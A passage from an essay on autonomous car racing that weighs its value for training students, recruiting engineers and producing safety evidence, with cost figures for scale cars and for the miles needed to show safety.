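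Indiana and Abu Dhabi also hope to attract technology companies and skilled workers, and racing is easier to justify on those grounds. Mitchell told Digital Engineering that 41 universities signed up for the first IAC, and that a year of simulated competition reduced them to 21 universities in nine teams. Students at the other 20 therefore got some training without the expense of a car. Gan and Labi describe Formula Student Driverless as a source of recruits for BMW and Volkswagen. They also list five young companies, including Driveblock and Code 19, that grew out of racing "and adjacent activities", which makes it hard to tell how many came from racing itself.

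Autonomous racing can train students even when their race fails. In 2021, two University of Waterloo students and their American teammates lost their car on its warm-up lap at Indianapolis when a GPS failure sent it into a wall. The university's *No regrets despite Indy crash* reports that they still learned a great deal. Most of that must have come from their months of preparation.

If training is the main aim, scale cars are the better buy. At the bulk price of $2,200 each, a university could equip 12 teams with NeoRacers for $26,400, less than a tenth of what one IAC car cost. Students would get no experience with the engine, the hydraulics or the consequences of a mistake at 250 km/h, so a sensible programme might start everyone on a small car and later move a few to the full-size one.

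Evidence of safety costs far more than any of this. At $5.50 a mile, the 3.9 million miles needed to rule out the human rate of reported injuries would cost about $22 million, and the 275 million miles needed for deaths would cost about $1.5 billion. A robotaxi company can recover some of that from passenger fares. A racing series has no comparable way to pay for so many miles, and no funder has asked one to drive that far.
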